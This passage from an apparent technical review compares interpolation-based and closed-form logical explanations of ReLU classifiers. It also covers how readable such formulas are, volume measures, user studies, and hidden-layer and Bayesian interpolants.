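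The comparison leaves out VeriX's faster successors. Kolárik and colleagues could run VeriX+ only on simpler benchmarks with shallow networks, and they leave a comparison with the method of Bassan and colleagues to future work. The results therefore show a clear gain over Direct and VeriX, but not over the fastest current methods.

### Why fixing gives larger explanations

One would expect fixing to make explanations smaller, because it adds constraints. To test this, Kolárik and colleagues computed "strong" explanations for heart-attack networks with one to four hidden layers and checked which regions contained which:

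| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Direct and Guide-all explanations are equivalent | 98% |
| Guide-all explanation lies inside the Hybrid one | 95% |
| Guide-all explanation lies inside the Fix-all one | 100% |
| Hybrid explanation lies inside the Fix-all one | 98% |

The configuration that restricts the network most gave the most general explanations. Kolárik and colleagues conclude that the region sharing the sample's activation pattern is still large enough, and that interpolation generalizes more easily within it because the constraints are convex and leave fewer cases to consider.

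The small network suggests a more specific reason. When Direct rules out that h2 is on, the strong algorithm returns x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3, whose boundary passes through the sample. Fix-all doesn't need this refutation and instead adds the configuration constraint x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0, whose boundary is where h2 switches on. So Direct requires h2 to be at least as far from switching on as it is at the sample, while Fix-all only requires h2 to be off.

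The comparison of the outputs still goes through interpolation. In the restricted network, class c2 would require 2x1 + x3 < 0. The solver can refute this with the sample's values, which gives 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5, or with the domain bounds x1 ≥ 0 and x3 ≥ 0, which adds no condition at all. The possible results, leaving aside the constraint 2x1 + x3 > 0, are:

| Configuration, with the strong algorithm | Formula | Share of the cube |
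|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuting each unit's opposite state | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 and 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 | 30% |
| Direct, using the network's output inequality | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 | 39% |
| Fix-all, using the sample's values | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 and 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 | 61% |
| Fix-all, using the domain bounds | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 | 83% |

The last region contains all the others. It contains the 39% region because any point satisfying both x2 > x1 + x3 and 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 would also have 2x1 + x3 > 17, but 2x1 + x3 is at most 12 in the cube.

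This would also explain why Hybrid's results fell between those of Guide-all and Fix-all. Hybrid places the boundary for its fixed units where they switch, but interpolation still places the boundary for its free units at the sample point.

Fix-all's advantage should therefore depend on the interpolation algorithm. The weak algorithm already moves the boundary for h2 to x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0, unless its proof also uses a domain bound. If the proof uses x2 ≤ 4, for example, the algorithm returns x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which covers only 50% of the cube. Kolárik and colleagues found that with weaker algorithms, the regions often overlapped without either containing the other. In their two-dimensional pictures for the weak algorithm and a one-layer network, Fix-all and Hybrid still covered the most area.

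The 100% in the table means that every Guide-all explanation lies inside the corresponding Fix-all explanation. Fix-all explanations stay within the sample's activation pattern, except where a unit close to zero was left free, so Guide-all explanations do too. This supports the earlier conjecture that unreduced interpolants record the state of every hidden unit. Even Hybrid explanations hardly ever crossed into other patterns, although Hybrid leaves units free to allow this.

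### The same region without interpolation

When every unit is fixed, a ReLU network is an affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant for each output. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derived this function layer by layer. Let W1 and b1 be the weights and constants of the first hidden layer. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on at the sample point and a 0 for each unit that is off. The weighted sums in the first layer are W1x + b1, and applying the ReLUs turns them into D1(W1x + b1). The weighted sums in the second layer are therefore

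W2D1(W1x + b1) + b2,

which is again a matrix times x plus a constant vector. Repeating this step gives every later weighted sum, including the outputs, in the same form. Chu and colleagues prove that the whole network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each responsible for one convex region of inputs.

We can now write down an explanation without a solver. It consists of these linear inequalities over the input features:

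- for each hidden unit that is on at the sample point, its weighted sum is positive
- for each hidden unit that is off, its weighted sum is zero or negative
- for each competing class, the score of c is higher

Together with the domain, the inequalities describe exactly the inputs that share the sample's activation pattern and get class c, up to ties between classes, so no explanation within that pattern can cover more. In the small network, where ties also go to c1, the inequalities are 2x1 + x3 > 0, x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 and 2x1 + x3 ≥ 0, which again give the 83% region.

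Six years before the interpolation studies, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues proved in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that such a formula guarantees the class, and they used it to explain predictions. For a 14-layer CIFAR10 network the size of the one Kolárik and colleagues used, the matrix products take about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The difficulty of the problem itself therefore does not explain the solver's timeouts on such networks.

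A Fix-all explanation is never larger than this closed-form region and can be smaller, as the 61% example shows. Interpolation could shorten the part of the formula that compares the classes, but the configuration constraints still add one inequality for each hidden unit, so it is hard to see what interpolation adds for Fix-all. Kolárik and colleagues cite neither of the two earlier papers and do not include the closed form in their experiments.

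Interpolation could improve on the closed form by describing regions that span more than one activation pattern. In the small network, the weak algorithm can return the entire class region, 91% of the cube, from a single proof, even though that region spans both states of h2. The closed form cannot do this. But the experiments give little sign that it happens on trained networks, at least with the strong algorithm. Running Hybrid with weaker algorithms and comparing the volume it covers with that of the closed form would show whether interpolation has an advantage there.

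The question matters because the region defined by a full activation pattern can be very small. Gopinath and colleagues warn that it may contain only the original input and a few others close to it. They studied a collision-avoidance network for drones with six hidden layers of 50 units each, using 384,221 labelled inputs. For one of the network's advisories, they proved 3,600 such regions from the on/off patterns of the units up to the fifth layer. Together, these regions covered 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 per region.

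To get larger regions, their algorithm starts from the full pattern and removes constraints. It frees whole layers, beginning with the last, until a verifier finds that the class is no longer guaranteed. It then tries to free single units in the layer where this happened. The number of verifier calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of units in the widest layer, which is 64 for a network with 14 layers of 50 units. The algorithm resembles Reduce and has the same weakness, since the verifier has to check a whole region of inputs on each call.

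Kolárik and colleagues offer some evidence that depth does not shrink their explanations too much. For three digits, they computed how far the pixels can be darkened without leaving the explanation, and the resulting images looked similar for networks with one and four hidden layers. They did not report a comparable test for the networks with up to 14 layers, which have many more units and therefore many more possible patterns.

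### How large the networks are

The 14-layer networks have 700 ReLUs and, for colour images, about 190,000 parameters, most of which connect the 3,072 inputs to the first hidden layer. The networks are deeper than those in the earlier interpolation study, but each layer is narrow. Kolárik and colleagues expect their method to work for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, without any change to the theory, but they have not yet tested this.

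Methods that select features have reached much larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* includes a convolutional network with seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. At this size, the verifier often times out before deciding whether a pixel can vary. The paper puts such a pixel in a separate group of unknowns and lets it vary in later checks, rather than keeping it fixed as the usual definition requires. Letting it vary makes it easier to find an input with a different class.

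On MNIST, this took 74 minutes per image, compared with about four hours under the usual definition. On average, 457 of the 784 pixels remained in the explanation. The method had found a change of class for 207 of these, and the other 249 were unknowns. Under the usual definition, it found no change of class. These averages come from only three images. The network was trained to resist small changes, and the guarantee covers only changes of up to a quarter of each free pixel's range. An explanation from the closed form or from an interpolant has no such limit, but its region may be tiny in other ways. *FAME* reports shorter explanations and running times than VeriX+ on medium-sized to large networks.

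Many networks in everyday use are larger still. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest 50-unit networks that Kolárik and colleagues explained. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. They also multiply computed values by one another, which linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. A faster search alone would therefore not be enough for these models.

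## Can people read the formulas?

Kolárik and colleagues found that a single explanation of a deep network can take up tens or even hundreds of megabytes, while VeriX's explanations need only a few kilobytes. Counting the inequalities understates the difficulty, because each one can involve every feature. The 209 inequalities of a typical digit explanation can contain about 164,000 coefficients. For the heart-attack network, Reduce leaves about four inequalities if one accepts the time it takes, but with 13 features these can still contain about 50 coefficients. Whether such a formula allows a certain cholesterol level depends on the patient's 12 other values.

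Kolárik and colleagues describe readability and generality in their survey as goals that often conflict. The abductive explanation "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" is easy to read but covers only a line. The goals don't conflict for the small network, where one inequality describes the whole class region, but they do when the boundary between the classes has many bends.

### Shortening the formula

The safest simplification removes inequalities that follow from the others. In "x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 and x1 + x3 ≥ 2", the second inequality is redundant because x2 is never negative, so the first already makes x1 + x3 at least 3. Removing it leaves the region unchanged, and the only drawback is the computing time. Reduce goes further and deletes any constraint that the guarantee doesn't need. Labbaf and colleagues advise using McMillan's Boolean rules rather than their dual, so that Reduce has conjunctions to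 shorten.

Rounding the coefficients would also make a formula easier to read, but the rounded formula can cover inputs of another class. If no feature is ever negative, one can avoid this by rounding down the coefficients on the left of "≥" and rounding up the threshold on the right, which shrinks the region slightly.

### Slices and projections

A slice keeps two features and sets all the others to the sample's values. Labbaf and colleagues give the example "2x1 + x3 ≥ 7 and x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 2", with x3 = 1. Substituting 1 for x3 leaves "x1 ≥ 3 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1", which anyone can draw. (The original pair of inequalities is also exactly what the strong algorithm would return for the small network at the sample point (3, 2, 1) if it refuted the opposite state of each hidden unit.)

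The guarantee holds at every point of a slice, but a slice varies only two features and keeps the sample's values for the rest. A patient with 13 features has 78 slices, one for each pair of features. Together, these slices still leave out every patient who differs from the sample in three or more features.

A projection includes a pair of values if the explanation covers that pair for at least one choice of the other features. For example, the strong interpolant 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 fills 39% of the cube. Its slice at x3 = 3 is 6x1 − 4x2 ≥ 2, which fills 58% of the square of x1 and x2. Its projection uses the most favourable value of x3, which is 4, and gives 6x1 − 4x2 ≥ −3, or 78% of the square. The pair x1 = 1, x2 = 2 is in the projection, but the explanation covers it only if x3 is at least 3.8. At x3 = 0, the network predicts the other class for this pair. A point in a projection therefore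 doesn't guarantee the prediction unless the values of the other features are also known.

With 11 hidden dimensions instead of one, the exaggeration can be much greater. Kolárik and colleagues note in the survey that a box's projection is the same as its slice, so projecting doesn't exaggerate the size of boxes. Pictures that compare projections of boxes and interpolants, as Labbaf and colleagues' do, can therefore make the interpolants look too large relative to the boxes.

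Computing an exact projection requires quantifier elimination, which takes a lot of computation because the number of inequalities can grow with each feature removed. Linear programming can approximate the projection of a convex region. It finds the region's farthest point in each of several directions in the plane of the two chosen features. Each solution gives one point on the projection's edge, and joining these points gives a polygon that may be slightly smaller than the exact projection.

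### One representative image

In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (ESANN, 2026), Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues use classical geometry to extract simpler objects from the formulas. They test this on the heart-attack network, which is 85% accurate, and the one-layer digit network, which is 96% accurate. They explain the same 303 patients and 50 digits as before, using the strong, mid and weak algorithms, which produce convex regions.

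For images, they compute the minimum-norm point, the point of the region with the smallest sum of squared feature values. Since black pixels have the value 0, this is the region's closest image to an entirely black one. Minimising a sum of squares under linear inequalities is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. For 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 in the small network, the solution is about (1.67, 0, 1.39). Compared with the sample (1, 1, 3), x2 and x3 are lower, and x1 is higher, which partly offsets the drop in x3.

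Leopardi and colleagues write that the minimum-norm point identifies the pixels that must be above 0 for the classification. This doesn't hold in general. In the small network, both x1 and x3 are positive at that point, but (0, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 0) also satisfy the formula, so neither has to be positive. The point is one example of an input with a small norm that satisfies the explanation, and other inputs that satisfy it may use different pixels.

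On the digits, the weak explanations gave sparse, fuzzy images and the strong ones gave denser images that looked more like the digit. Leopardi and colleagues take this to suggest that strong explanations suit images better. But a smaller region around the sample leaves less room to darken the image, so the region's minimum-norm point will tend to look more like the original. If resemblance to the digit were the criterion, the best explanation would be the sample itself, which doesn't generalize to any other image.

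The minimum-norm image works better as a measure of how far an explanation extends from the original image. Kolárik and colleagues used it this way in their work on neuron activations. They found that VeriX's explanations allowed only a few isolated pixels to turn black, even when each freed pixel could take any value. Strong interpolants allowed much more darkening. If the interpolant's region is convex, the guarantee also covers every blend between the original image and the darkened one.

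### The longest line

For medical data, Leopardi and colleagues look for the maximum diameter, the longest line segment inside the region. Its ends must be corners of the region, but a region in 13 dimensions can have a huge number of them. Their algorithm therefore picks two random points in the feature space, shifts each along one feature until it lies on the region's surface, and measures the distance between them. It repeats this a set number of times and keeps the longest segment. The true maximum may be longer, but because the region is convex, the network gives the same class everywhere on the segment found.

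The longest segment in a region can be read as a linear relation between features. This works well for the explanation x1 + x3 ≥ 4. In the square of x1 and x3, its region is a triangle whose longest segment runs from (4, 0) to (0, 4). This segment lies on the line x1 + x3 = 4, which expresses the trade-off between the two features.

Treating a box's longest segments as relations between features is misleading. The interval explanation "1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4" contains no relation between x1 and x3, but its longest segments are the two diagonals, one suggesting that x3 rises with x1 and the other that it falls.

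If a region is roughly round, the direction of its longest segment also means little. Leopardi and colleagues check for this by measuring the region's length in many evenly spread directions. If the variance is below 2%, they call the region spherical and disregard the relation, as they did for four of the explanations they plotted. The check would not exclude the box above, because it is three times as long in one direction as in the other.

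### Measuring how much an explanation covers

One can also compare the regions numerically instead of by eye. The survey lists volume as well as the two measures used in the earlier comparisons, subset checks and the number of fixed features. Volume puts all explanations on one scale, even those for different sample points, but it is zero if any continuous feature is fixed. Kolárik and colleagues suggest then comparing the number of fixed features and computing the volume within the remaining dimensions.

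In the small network, the box "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2" and the interpolant 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 are almost equal on all three measures. Neither fixes a feature, neither contains the other, and they cover 38% and 39% of the cube. None of these measures captures the fact that the box limits features separately while the interpolant lets them compensate for each other.

Leopardi and colleagues estimate volume by the Monte Carlo method, which draws random points from the feature space and counts the share that satisfies the formula. These are their averages for the heart-attack network, with a column added for the size of a box of equal volume that allows every feature the same share of its domain:

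| Algorithm | Share of the feature space | Range per feature in an equal box | Average share of a two-feature slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.00077% | 40% | 0% |
| mid | 0.034% | 54% | 34% |
| weak | 0.35% | 65% | 49% |

A box that allows each feature 65% of its range is fairly generous, but it fills only a tiny share of the whole space because volumes shrink quickly in 13 dimensions. The zero for strong slices probably occurs because the boundaries of Farkas interpolants all pass through the sample point. In a two-dimensional slice, about 50 half-planes whose edges all meet at one point usually have only that point in common.

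Leopardi and colleagues don't report volumes for interval explanations, so the comparison that Labbaf and colleagues left open is still unresolved. But those interval explanations kept about a fifth of the features fixed on average, so many of them must have zero volume.

For mid explanations, 100,000 random points gave an average error of 15% in 3.6 seconds, and ten million gave 1% in 97 seconds. Within two-feature slices, the errors were 3% and 0.02%. Leopardi and colleagues write that the figures are similar for the other algorithms, but this is hard to believe for the strong algorithm. A region of the average size it produces would contain fewer than one of 100,000 random points. It would contain only about 77 of ten million, which implies an error of around 11% even with the larger sample.

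The method cannot work for digits. Even a box that allowed each of the 784 pixels 90% of its range would fill only about 10⁻³⁶ of the feature space, so no random point would ever land in it. For patients, volume is also a weak measure because it gives every combination of values equal weight, including combinations that no real patient has. Counting the actual patients an explanation covers would be a useful complement.

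### What a clinician could conclude from one plot

One of Leopardi and colleagues' plots shows age and cholesterol for a single patient, with the areas that the network rates as high and low risk, the weak explanation as a polygon, and its longest segment as a line. They write the line as

0.3 ≤ X1 ≤ 1 and X5 = −0.096·X1 + 0.24,

where X1 is age and X5 is cholesterol, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 0 and 1 stand for the lowest and highest values in the public dataset, 29 and 77 years and 126 and 564 mg/dl, the line runs from age 43 with a cholesterol level of 219 to age 77 with a level of 189.

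The network's rating stays the same throughout the polygon, so a clinician could conclude that this patient would get the same rating at age 60 with a cholesterol level of 204. Because the plot is a slice, this holds only if the other 11 indicators keep the patient's values. The printed formula doesn't include that condition. A patient with the same age and cholesterol but a different blood pressure might get the other rating.

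The line is the longest of many that fit inside the polygon, and others slope differently, so its downward slope does not mean that cholesterol has to fall with age to keep the rating. The class may also extend beyond the polygon, so leaving the polygon does not necessarily change the rating.

A clinician also can't use the plot to determine whether lowering the patient's cholesterol would reduce the risk of a heart attack, because the plot shows how the network responds to changed inputs, and a real treatment could affect several indicators at once. The network is wrong about roughly one patient in seven, and the guarantee doesn't reduce that error rate.

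A plot like this can still help a clinician find possible faults in the network, such as the surprising link between lower blood pressure and high risk mentioned earlier. Few people would spot that link in a list of 51 inequalities with 13 coefficients each.

### Does an unreadable formula explain anything?

The 2024 survey *Logic-Based Explainability* describes the purpose of explainable AI as giving human decision-makers explanations they can understand. By that standard, a 100-megabyte formula is not an explanation on its own. Leopardi and colleagues call their own starting formulas unreadable.

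Kolárik and colleagues argue that a large formula can still be interpreted, since a program can compute a minimum-norm image from it in seconds. On this view, the verified formula is for computers to process, and people look only at what programs derive from it.

This answer is convincing for slices, segments and points, which lie inside the verified region, so its guarantee covers them. It is weaker for projections, which don't lie entirely inside that region. Some views don't need the large formula. Running the network once confirms the class of a single image, and Capture computes a slice directly. The full formula is more useful when several people want different views of the same decision, or when a program has to check whole ranges of inputs.

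Another approach is to translate an explanation into more familiar terms. *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations* assumes a logical theory of the subject area, which an AI system can use to make explanations more intelligible after generating them. For interpolants, the theory would need names for weighted sums of features. Doctors use such sums as risk scores, but usually with a few round coefficients.

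### Tests with human readers

There seem to be no user studies of interpolants or of abductive explanations with proved guarantees. Leopardi and colleagues say that their methods make explanations usable for physicians without training in logic, but they don't report testing this with anyone. The available evidence comes from studies of other kinds of logical explanation.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can understand formal specifications. They asked 62 participants, some familiar with formal methods, to judge whether sets of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to judge specifications valid, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones.

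The formulas in Siu and colleagues' study were in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities change over time, so they may be harder to grasp than linear inequalities. The solver has already proved that an interpolant is sound, so nobody has to check that by eye. But a reader still has to work out which inputs the interpolant covers, and the study's results suggest that even experts shouldn't trust their impression of that.

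Simplification can help, at least with short explanations in words. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught participants invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as when a cactus grows slowly. For each rule, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. One group got the full explanations. For other groups, the researchers removed irrelevant details, merged details when the difference between them didn't matter (such as "water" and "mud" into "water or mud"), or did both. Merging details made participants more accurate, and removing details made them faster.

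Removing details had a drawback similar to that of a slice. In one example, a flower has a scent only if it has spiky leaves and meets two other conditions. The shortened rule dropped the spiky-leaf condition because every flower in the set had spiky leaves, so it would give the wrong answer for a smooth-leaved flower that met the other two. The full explanations in this experiment had only about half a dozen conditions, so the results may not apply to formulas with dozens of inequalities.

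People may also pay little attention to an explanation they can read. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, participants classified images and texts with an AI prediction and an explanation in an inductive, deductive or abductive style. "Abductive" here refers to a style of reasoning and doesn't imply a proof. Participants based their decisions mainly on the image or text itself and were usually overconfident. Inductive explanations led them to rely too much on the AI's advice.

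## Can interpolants be written in terms of hidden layers?

The explanations so far are formulas over the input features, because formula A contained no other variables. Dividing the same constraints differently gives formulas over hidden units. Suppose A describes the inputs and every computation up to a certain hidden layer, and B describes the rest of the network and the condition that it predicts another class. If no connection skips a layer, A and B share only the units of that layer, so any interpolant is a formula about those units. McMillan's 2003 method for circuits divides its constraints in a similar way, after the first step of a run.

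### Cutting the small network

In the small network, A now consists of "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 3" and the definitions of h1 and h2. B consists of the definitions of o1 and o2 and the condition o1 < o2, which together imply h1 < 4h2. At the sample point, h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so the Farkas interpolant is h1 − 4h2 ≥ 5 and its dual is h1 ≥ 4h2. The dual describes the whole class region of c1 using two variables instead of three.

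A can also describe a region of inputs, and the interpolant then splits one proof into two. Suppose we want to prove that every allowed input with x1 + x3 ≥ 4 gets class c1. The formula "h1 ≥ 0 and h2 = 0" can stand in the middle:

- In the first half of the network, x2 is at most 4, so −x1 + x2 − x3 is never positive and h2 is 0. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so h1 ≥ 0.
- In the second half, h2 = 0 gives o1 = h1 and o2 = −h1, so o1 ≥ o2.

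Neither proof uses the other half of the network. We can also reuse the second proof. To show that the inputs with x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 1 also get c1, we only need to check that h2 is 0 for them.

The interpolant must preserve any relation between hidden units that the second half of the network depends on. For inputs with x3 = 0 and 4x2 ≤ 5x1, h1 = 2x1 and h2 is at most x1/4, so h1 ≥ 4h2 holds and the network outputs c1. The smallest box around their hidden values is 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.8. This box contains the point h1 = 0, h2 = 0.8, which leads to c2, so no box can serve as the interpolant, but the single linear inequality h1 ≥ 4h2 can.

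Boxes are nonetheless common in verification because they take little computation. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) cuts a network at a hidden layer, computes a box containing all values the layer can take, and then analyses only the second part. It does this to fit the problem onto an Ising machine, a special-purpose optimiser with a limited number of binary variables. If the second part maps no point in the box to another class, the box is a Craig interpolant. Otherwise, the method can't tell whether the network is not robust or the box is too large.

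A simple formula over a hidden layer can describe a complicated region of inputs. For example, h1 + 4h2 ≥ 8 is one inequality, but in terms of the inputs it means "2x1 + x3 ≥ 8 or −2x1 + 4x2 − 3x3 ≥ 8". This region isn't convex, because the inputs (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) satisfy the formula and the point halfway between them does not. The two satisfying inputs get different classes, so the formula doesn't explain either class. To test an input against a hidden-layer formula, one has to run the first part of the network, and the formula means little to a reader who doesn't know what the hidden units respond to.

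### Bayesian interpolants

McMillan proposed in 2020 to learn formulas over hidden units from data instead of deriving them from a proof. Let A be the premise "the input is this image", and let C be the conclusion "the network predicts class c". The user chooses a set of variables V, typically the units of one hidden layer, and a level of certainty α, such as 0.98. A Bayesian interpolant is a formula I over V with

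P(I | A) ≥ α and P(C | I) ≥ α.

So I is probably true given the premise A, and the conclusion C is probably true given I. A and C don't need to share any variables, because the probability distribution of the inputs connects them. P(C | I) is the interpolant's precision, the share of inputs satisfying I that get class c. P(I | C) is its recall, the share of inputs with class c that satisfy I. An explanation of one image doesn't need high recall, but if only a few data points satisfy I, any estimate of its precision is unreliable.

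The search uses conditions of the form "unit ≥ number" and "unit ≤ number". For each unit, the program takes the tightest lower bound and the tightest upper bound that hold for the image and for at least a share γ of the data with class c. Of these bounds, it picks the one with the highest precision. If the precision is below α, the program discards the data that violate the chosen bound, multiplies γ by a factor μ slightly below 1, and looks for another bound to add. It stops when the precision reaches α or the formula reaches a maximum length.

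Here is the search on the small network for the sample point (1, 1, 3), with nine inputs as data, α = 0.95, γ = 1 and μ = 0.9:

| Input | h1 | h2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | 5 | 0 | c1 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 5 | 0 | c1 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 6 | 1 | c1 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 10 | 0 | c1 |
| (0, 2, 3) | 3 | 0 | c1 |
| (2, 4, 0) | 4 | 2 | c2 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | c2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | c2 |
| (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 4 | c2 |

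The bound h1 ≥ 3 holds for all five inputs of class c1 and one of class c2, so its precision is 5/6. The bound h2 ≤ 1 holds for the same five inputs and two of class c2, so its precision is 5/7. The other two bounds exclude nothing. The program picks h1 ≥ 3 and keeps the six inputs that satisfy it. Adding h2 ≤ 1 then removes (2, 4, 0), the only remaining input of class c2, and the program returns "h1 ≥ 3 and h2 ≤ 1".

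This formula is correct for all nine inputs but wrong for (1, 3, 1), where h1 is 3, h2 is 1, and the network predicts c2. Still, if every point of the cube is equally likely, the network predicts c1 for about 99.7% of the inputs that satisfy the formula.

The same input shows why two probable steps don't guarantee a probable conclusion. Let A be "the input is (1, 3, 1)". Then P(I | A) = 1 and P(C | I) ≈ 0.997, yet P(C | A) = 0. The second probability is an average over all inputs that satisfy I, and A may select only the exceptions. We could conclude that P(C | A) ≥ α² if C were independent of A given I. McMillan calls his proofs naïve because they make this kind of assumption, which he concedes may be unjustified.

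He accepts the weakness because he wants short explanations that predict well, and he tests their predictions on separate data. When the network has already classified an image, the explanation doesn't have to establish the class. He also warns that a Bayesian interpolant is a statistical explanation, not a causal one, since the units in it might merely correlate with the output. He thinks this doesn't matter to someone who wants confidence in a prediction rather than an account of how the network reached it.

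### Three units out of 4,732

McMillan tested the method on a digit-recognition network with 98.2% accuracy. He learned the formulas from 20,000 training images, using a layer of 4,732 units that each depend on a 4 × 4 pixel patch. With α = 0.98, γ = 0.55 and μ = 0.9, the formulas for the digit seven averaged 3.2 conditions, with a precision of 0.982 and a recall of 0.123. So about three units are enough to predict a seven with 98% precision, but each formula applies to only about one in eight of the images that the network calls a seven. Across 1,000 images of all ten digits, the best compromise was similar, with about 3.3 conditions and a precision of around 0.98 on test images. Lowering γ gave shorter formulas that held for fewer images and were slightly less precise on new images because they overfitted the training data.

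The formulas are short, but the units were hard to interpret. Some that looked like edge detectors were in fact used in dark parts of the image. He therefore applied the method again to explain each condition on a unit by conditions on the 16 pixels the unit depends on. The resulting formulas used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. For a seven, they typically required bright pixels at the upper right corner of the digit and dark ones above and to the left of its strokes. Computing both formulas took 2.8 seconds per image.

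If the errors of the separate steps were independent, the pixel formulas should have had a precision of about 0.98⁴, or 0.92. The measured precision was 0.996. But their average recall was only 0.005, and 51% of the 1,000 formulas held for none of the 40,000 images in the test, so the precision figure comes from the other 49%. The pixel formulas predicted the network's output better than did the unit formulas they were meant to explain. McMillan suspects that, because neighbouring pixels are correlated, the pixel conditions imply tighter bounds on the units than the unit formulas require.

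McMillan compared the pixel formulas with four other methods on ten images of sevens. Three of them, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Guided Grad-CAM, use gradients to estimate how strongly each pixel or region influences the output. The first two marked almost the entire digit as relevant, and Grad-CAM narrowed it down somewhat for some images. None of the three took account of the dark background. The fourth, the Contrastive Explanation Method, looks for a part of the digit that the network still classifies as a seven, along with background pixels that would change the class if they lit up. It singled out a small area in some cases, but one could draw a two or a four that fitted the explanation equally well. The comparison rests on one digit and on his own reading of the pictures, but it does show that a formula, unlike a map of influential pixels, gives a prediction that one can test.

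Bayesian interpolants seem to have no direct successor. Most later work on hidden layers follows a line of research that began a year earlier, in which researchers try to prove the learned formulas.

### Activation patterns that split a proof

In their 2019 study, Gopinath and colleagues also looked for patterns within a single layer. Such a pattern requires some of the layer's units to be on and others off, and lets the rest be either. They call the pattern a layer property if every input that produces it gets the same class. In the small network, "h2 is off" is a layer property of c1 and covers 83% of the cube. On/off patterns cannot cover the rest of c1, because both units are on for (3, 4, 0), which gets c1, and for (2, 4, 0), which gets c2.

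To find candidate patterns, the method runs the network on many inputs, records which units of the layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the class from this record. Each branch point in the tree tests whether one unit is on, so every path from the root to a leaf is a list of on/off conditions. The method discards paths that mix classes and ranks the others by support, the number of inputs that satisfy them. The solver Reluplex then checks whether a pattern guarantees the class for all inputs. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, the method adds to the pattern every unit that has the same state for all the supporting inputs. If the proof still fails, the method fixes all units of the layer to their states for a single input, and if that fails too, it abandons the pattern.

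On the collision-avoidance network for drones, learning patterns for all six layers took four and a half minutes. One pattern in the fifth layer, for the advisory "clear of conflict", held for 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs. A single layer's pattern can therefore cover far more inputs than the full patterns described earlier. However, Reluplex could prove the property only after the pattern was refined. In one of the proofs, the refined pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units, so the proof may cover far fewer inputs than the pattern the tree learned.

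Gopinath and colleagues explicitly use layer patterns as interpolants. To prove that every input in a region A leads to a certain advisory, they prove that A implies the pattern and that the pattern implies the advisory. They tried this on three properties, each stating that all inputs within certain ranges of distance, angle and speed lead to "clear of conflict":

| Property | Direct proof | Supporting inputs in the region that fit the pattern | With the pattern |
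|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 195 of 195 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | no result after 12 hours | 5,276 of 7,618 | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 256 of 441 | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only property 1 is strictly a case of interpolation. The solver needed 2 minutes for the first half and 5 minutes for the second, and the total is still well below 31 minutes when the time for learning the patterns is included. For the other two properties, the pattern did not cover the region, so A could not imply the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues instead used the activation patterns of known inputs to divide the region into many small pieces and checked these in parallel. The times in the table are for the slowest pieces, so they understate the total computation. The gain in these two cases comes from dividing the inputs, and the hidden-layer formula was used only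 to choose where to divide them.

They also translated layer properties back into input features by deletion, preserving the layer pattern instead of the class. This produces an abductive explanation by way of a hidden layer. For one property of the second layer, it showed that the speeds of both aircraft are irrelevant when the distance and the two angles have certain values. Experts on the system confirmed that this was true and that they had not known it.

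For a more accurate digit network, they skipped the proofs and used the patterns as shortcuts. Whenever an image satisfied a pattern in an early layer, the program returned the corresponding digit without computing the remaining layers. This cut the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

### From on/off patterns to thresholds

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that now implements the method. Its rules can now contain thresholds as well as on/off conditions, as McMillan's do. In the small network, "h1 ≥ 4 and h2 ≤ 1" is such a rule. Unlike the rule learned from nine inputs above, it is sound, because it implies h1 ≥ 4h2. It also covers some inputs where h2 is on, which no sound on/off pattern could. But a list of thresholds still describes a box over the hidden units, so it cannot express h1 ≥ 4h2 itself.

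To prove a rule, the tool computes the smallest box around the training images that satisfy it, both in the pixels and in the hidden layer, and the verifier Marabou looks for a misclassified input within these bounds. The guarantee doesn't extend to images outside the box. In a demonstration on digits, the tool proved a rule for the digit five in 15 seconds. But this rule concerns the last layer, whose ten units are evidently the scores of the ten digits, so the proof had to cover very little of the network. A rule for the digit two, one layer earlier, was much harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine competing digits and timed out on the other three.

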